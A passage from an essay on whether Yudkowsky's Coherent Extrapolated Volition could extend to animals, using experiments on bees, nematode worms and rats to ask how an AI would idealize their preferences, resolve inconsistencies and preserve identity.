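CEV would give an idealized person all the AI's relevant knowledge, but it is hard to say what that could mean for a bee, who could not understand that a scientist fills the feeders with a pipette. A sensible limit would be the facts she could discover by foraging. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain someone's idealized wishes to their present self. We can't explain anything to a bee, but we could count the visits she would need before she chose yellow herself. By that measure, the swapped feeders require only a very short extrapolation.

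The worm is much harder because, according to Brown and Birch, nothing in its circuit seems to represent food separately from the odour. They don't discuss extrapolation, but their account seems to imply that a modeller must decide what the worm wants before anyone can say whether crossing the fructose was a mistake.

| What the modeller decides the worm wants | Was crossing a mistake? | What would help? |
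|---|---|---|
| The odour | No, it reached the odour | Diacetyl inside the ring |
| Food | Yes, there was none outside | Bacteria inside the ring |
| Survival | Yes, it risked drying out for nothing | Removing the fructose |

Evolution doesn't settle what the worm wants. Its ancestors that approached diacetyl passed on the attraction only because they survived and had offspring, so a modeller who went by evolutionary purpose could just as well conclude that the worm wants offspring.

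Research on what worms eat gives the modeller slightly more evidence. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes evidence that worms learn which bacteria are good for them. Newly hatched worms that have never eaten gather equally on better and worse bacteria, and the preference for the better ones takes about a day to develop fully. Mutants that have trouble eating show a stronger preference than normal worms do between two strains that probably smell the same, which suggests that worms learn from eating. An AI could therefore ask what a worm would choose after trying both foods, just as it could ask what the bee would choose after visiting both feeders.

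Experience doesn't always correct an animal's preferences, though. Researchers have reversed worms' food preferences by pairing the less preferred food with methamphetamine or cocaine. Most people would say that a worm learns something true when it finds out which bacteria help it grow, and that the drug misleads it. But the worm moves towards its new favourite in both cases, so whoever builds the model has to decide which experiences count as learning the truth, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

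### Making preferences consistent

Some preferences conflict even when the facts are right. Arbital describes someone who would take onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. It suggests several ways to help them:

- offer all three toppings at once and see which they pick;
- give them the one they would enjoy most;
- let them choose for themselves and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous;
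- work out what they would ask for once they understood that their preferences were circular.

The last of these needs reflection, but the others could apply to animals.

Imagine a bee with a circular preference. She prefers a hot feeder with 40% sucrose to a cool one nearby with 20%, and the cool one nearby to a cool one far away with 30%, but she also prefers the one far away to the hot one. An AI could offer her all three, but adding a third option can change which of the other two an animal prefers. Katzen and colleagues report that this generally doesn't happen when worms choose between odours, but with a considerable number of exceptions. So the bee's choice might not reveal a preference she already had. The AI could instead give her the feeder she enjoyed most, if she enjoys anything, but nobody knows how to measure a bee's enjoyment. The best it can do may be to leave all three feeders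 out and keep them free of poison.

The same difficulty arises when a rat weighs sweetness against cold. If Cabanac is right that rats compare everything by how pleasant it is, an AI could estimate how much cold each level of sweetness is worth to a rat, and treat choices that don't fit as mistakes. But if Simon Brown is right to doubt that there is such a common currency, an AI that made a rat's preferences consistent would be making up how much cold the sweetness was worth. The AI would also have to decide which choice to trust if a rat accepted more cold when choosing from a warm shelter than when already in the tunnel. People usually trust the decisions they make when calm and can tell us so, but a rat can't tell us which of its choices it stands by.

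Worms are surprisingly consistent in their choices. Economists have a strict test for this kind of consistency. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2. She buys two apples and three oranges, although three apples and two oranges would have cost only $7, so she seems to prefer the basket she bought. The next day, apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and she spends her $8 on three apples and two oranges, even though the first day's basket would now cost only $7. If she always likes to have more fruit, no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases.

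Katzen and colleagues gave worms similar choices between two kinds of bacteria. One kind makes worms grow quickly, and the other is a food of medium quality. They held each worm partly still, varied how plentiful the two kinds were, and used electrical recordings to measure how much the worm ate. The worms' choices passed the test, both before and after they had experienced the foods. Worms are less consistent when choosing between pairs of odours. In earlier research, those choices usually formed a consistent ranking, but exceptions were common.

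A modeller might therefore find no inconsistencies to fix in the worm's food choices. Katzen and colleagues stress that choosing consistently doesn't require reasoning about the choices, so consistency doesn't show that the worm has wishes in any richer sense. It would let an AI predict how much of one food makes up for the loss of another, but not whether the worm would mind going without both.

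### Adding powers of reflection

People have views about what they ought to want. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. The AI can use Fred's ideals to decide which of his desires to drop. As far as anyone knows, a rat has no ideals about what sort of rat to be, so a modeller would have to choose what counts as improving it.

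Moret replies that humans can't work out their own idealized wishes either, and that the AI would give both humans and animals the abilities they lack. He is right that lacking these abilities does not by itself separate animals from people. But people already have standards for good thinking and some idea of how they would like to change, which an AI could follow, whereas it would have to supply both for a rat.

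A modelled rat would at least have plenty to reflect on, since it would remember which foods were good, what each action led to and how cold the maze was. It might decide that a tasty bait isn't worth frostbite when there is chow at home, or that it is, depending on how heavily it weighed later pain against immediate pleasure. If the AI took that weight from the rat's behaviour, the modelled rat would probably make the trip, as the real rats did. A more prudent weight would come from the AI rather than the rat.

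If a worker bumblebee could think about her life, she might care about her own meals, the colony or neither. We can't tell which from the experiments with heat and sugar. She takes much of what she collects back to the nest, so the same flights to the best feeder feed both her and the colony.

If a modeller added a human-like intellect to a worm, almost all the thinking would come from that addition, and the resulting mind would have very little to do with the worm. Yudkowsky jokes about the opposite fault, in which someone replaces a person called Fred with a potted plant, interprets its waving leaves, and calls the result Fred's volition.

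Two tests could check whether a reflective model's wishes come from the animal. An AI could model the same rat with two different but equally reasonable sets of reflective powers, and see whether the two models had the same wishes. It could also add the same powers to models of a rat, a bee and a worm. If all three models had the same wishes, those wishes would probably have come from the added powers. Nobody can run these tests yet, but a worm seems likely to fail both.

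Yudkowsky's 2004 account includes a rule that would reduce the danger of getting this wrong. The further someone's idealized wishes are from anything they could now understand, the less the AI should act on them, but it should discount warnings much less than positive instructions. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't grasp. That is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake.

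If the same rule applied to squirrels, an idealized squirrel's demand to rule the Earth would carry little weight, but its objection to destroying forests might carry a lot. This would make Yudkowsky's God-Emperors less worrying. Reflection would also add little, since we can already guess most of the warnings an animal would give, such as not to hurt it.

### Whether the improved mind speaks for the animal

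Moret discusses Roman Yampolskiy's objection that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by an AI. On this view, the extrapolated humans would be so unlike us that living by their values would mean the end of us. The same objection would apply to animals.

Moret's main reply is that the AI changes only its models, so the real animals still exist. He adds that the modelled animals might never ask for the real ones to be enhanced, and that even a radical enhancement could preserve an animal's identity. He considers two accounts of what preserving identity requires.

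- On the somatic account, an animal is a living organism and lasts as long as its metabolism keeps working. Improving a rat's mind would then preserve the rat if it left the metabolism intact.
- On the psychological account, an animal lasts as long as its mental life is continuous. The changes would have to be gradual and add abilities without removing old ones, and the animal would have to keep its memories and many of its desires and relationships. A person should also choose each step freely. For an animal that can't do so, the change must not undermine its control over its own life.

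This is a good answer to the fear that extrapolation would kill anyone. But a being can survive a change without its later preferences counting as its earlier ones. A baby and the adult it becomes are the same individual, but the adult's taste for strong coffee is no reason to give coffee to the baby. We would need a further reason to treat what the improved rat wants as what the rat wants now.

For the simplest animals, neither account of identity settles which of many possible models an AI should follow. On the somatic account, a worm could acquire almost any mind and still be the same worm, so identity rules out almost none of the models. The psychological account constrains a model of a rat more, because a rat has many memories and desires to keep, but a modeller could preserve everything a worm has learned and still invent nearly all of its thoughts.

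Moret expects the models to have better justified ethical views than we do, which raises another problem. If good reasoning leads every mind to the same conclusions, idealized humans would reach them without the help of idealized squirrels. If the conclusions depend on the mind that starts the reasoning, it matters a great deal whether the model still represents the squirrel. Moret's case for including animals depends at least partly on the second possibility, because he fears that idealized humans might not care enough about animals.

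### Acting on what the animal feels now

An AI could instead consider how good or bad animals' experiences are, and consider idealized wishes only for humans. It would relieve a rat's pain without working out what the rat would think of pain if it knew more and could reflect. Most of Moret's argument about astronomical suffering would also support this approach. He says the victims would want almost nothing except to prevent the suffering, and an AI doesn't need to model how a mouse would reflect to know that.

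The AI would still have to count what a rat will feel later as well as what it feels now, since an injection that hurts now may spare the rat weeks of illness. An AI whose only goal was to make rats feel good might also do something many people would find disturbing, such as wiring them all up to the brain stimulation they never seem to get enough of. A person could think about such a life and reject it. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for a rat too needs a reason other than what the rat would say on reflection.

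Yudkowsky's objections would still apply in a modified form, because programmers who told an AI to count animals' feelings would be building in a moral view that might be mistaken and that some people reject. Moret could add that the view might be too narrow, since an animal may want things we have not thought of. But counting feelings directly would avoid his most speculative step, which is guessing what a squirrel would want if it could reason.

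For the bee with the swapped feeders, this approach usually leads to the same result as correcting her expectations. If she enjoys sucrose, the AI should help her find the yellow feeder. If she feels nothing, this approach gives the AI no reason to help, even though her corrected preference for yellow is just as clear.

An AI that counted only feelings would have to decide whether anything feels good or bad to the worm, rather than choose between odour, food and survival. If something does, the AI would also have to decide whether it is the smell, the meal or the escape from the fructose. It would currently have almost no evidence on either point.
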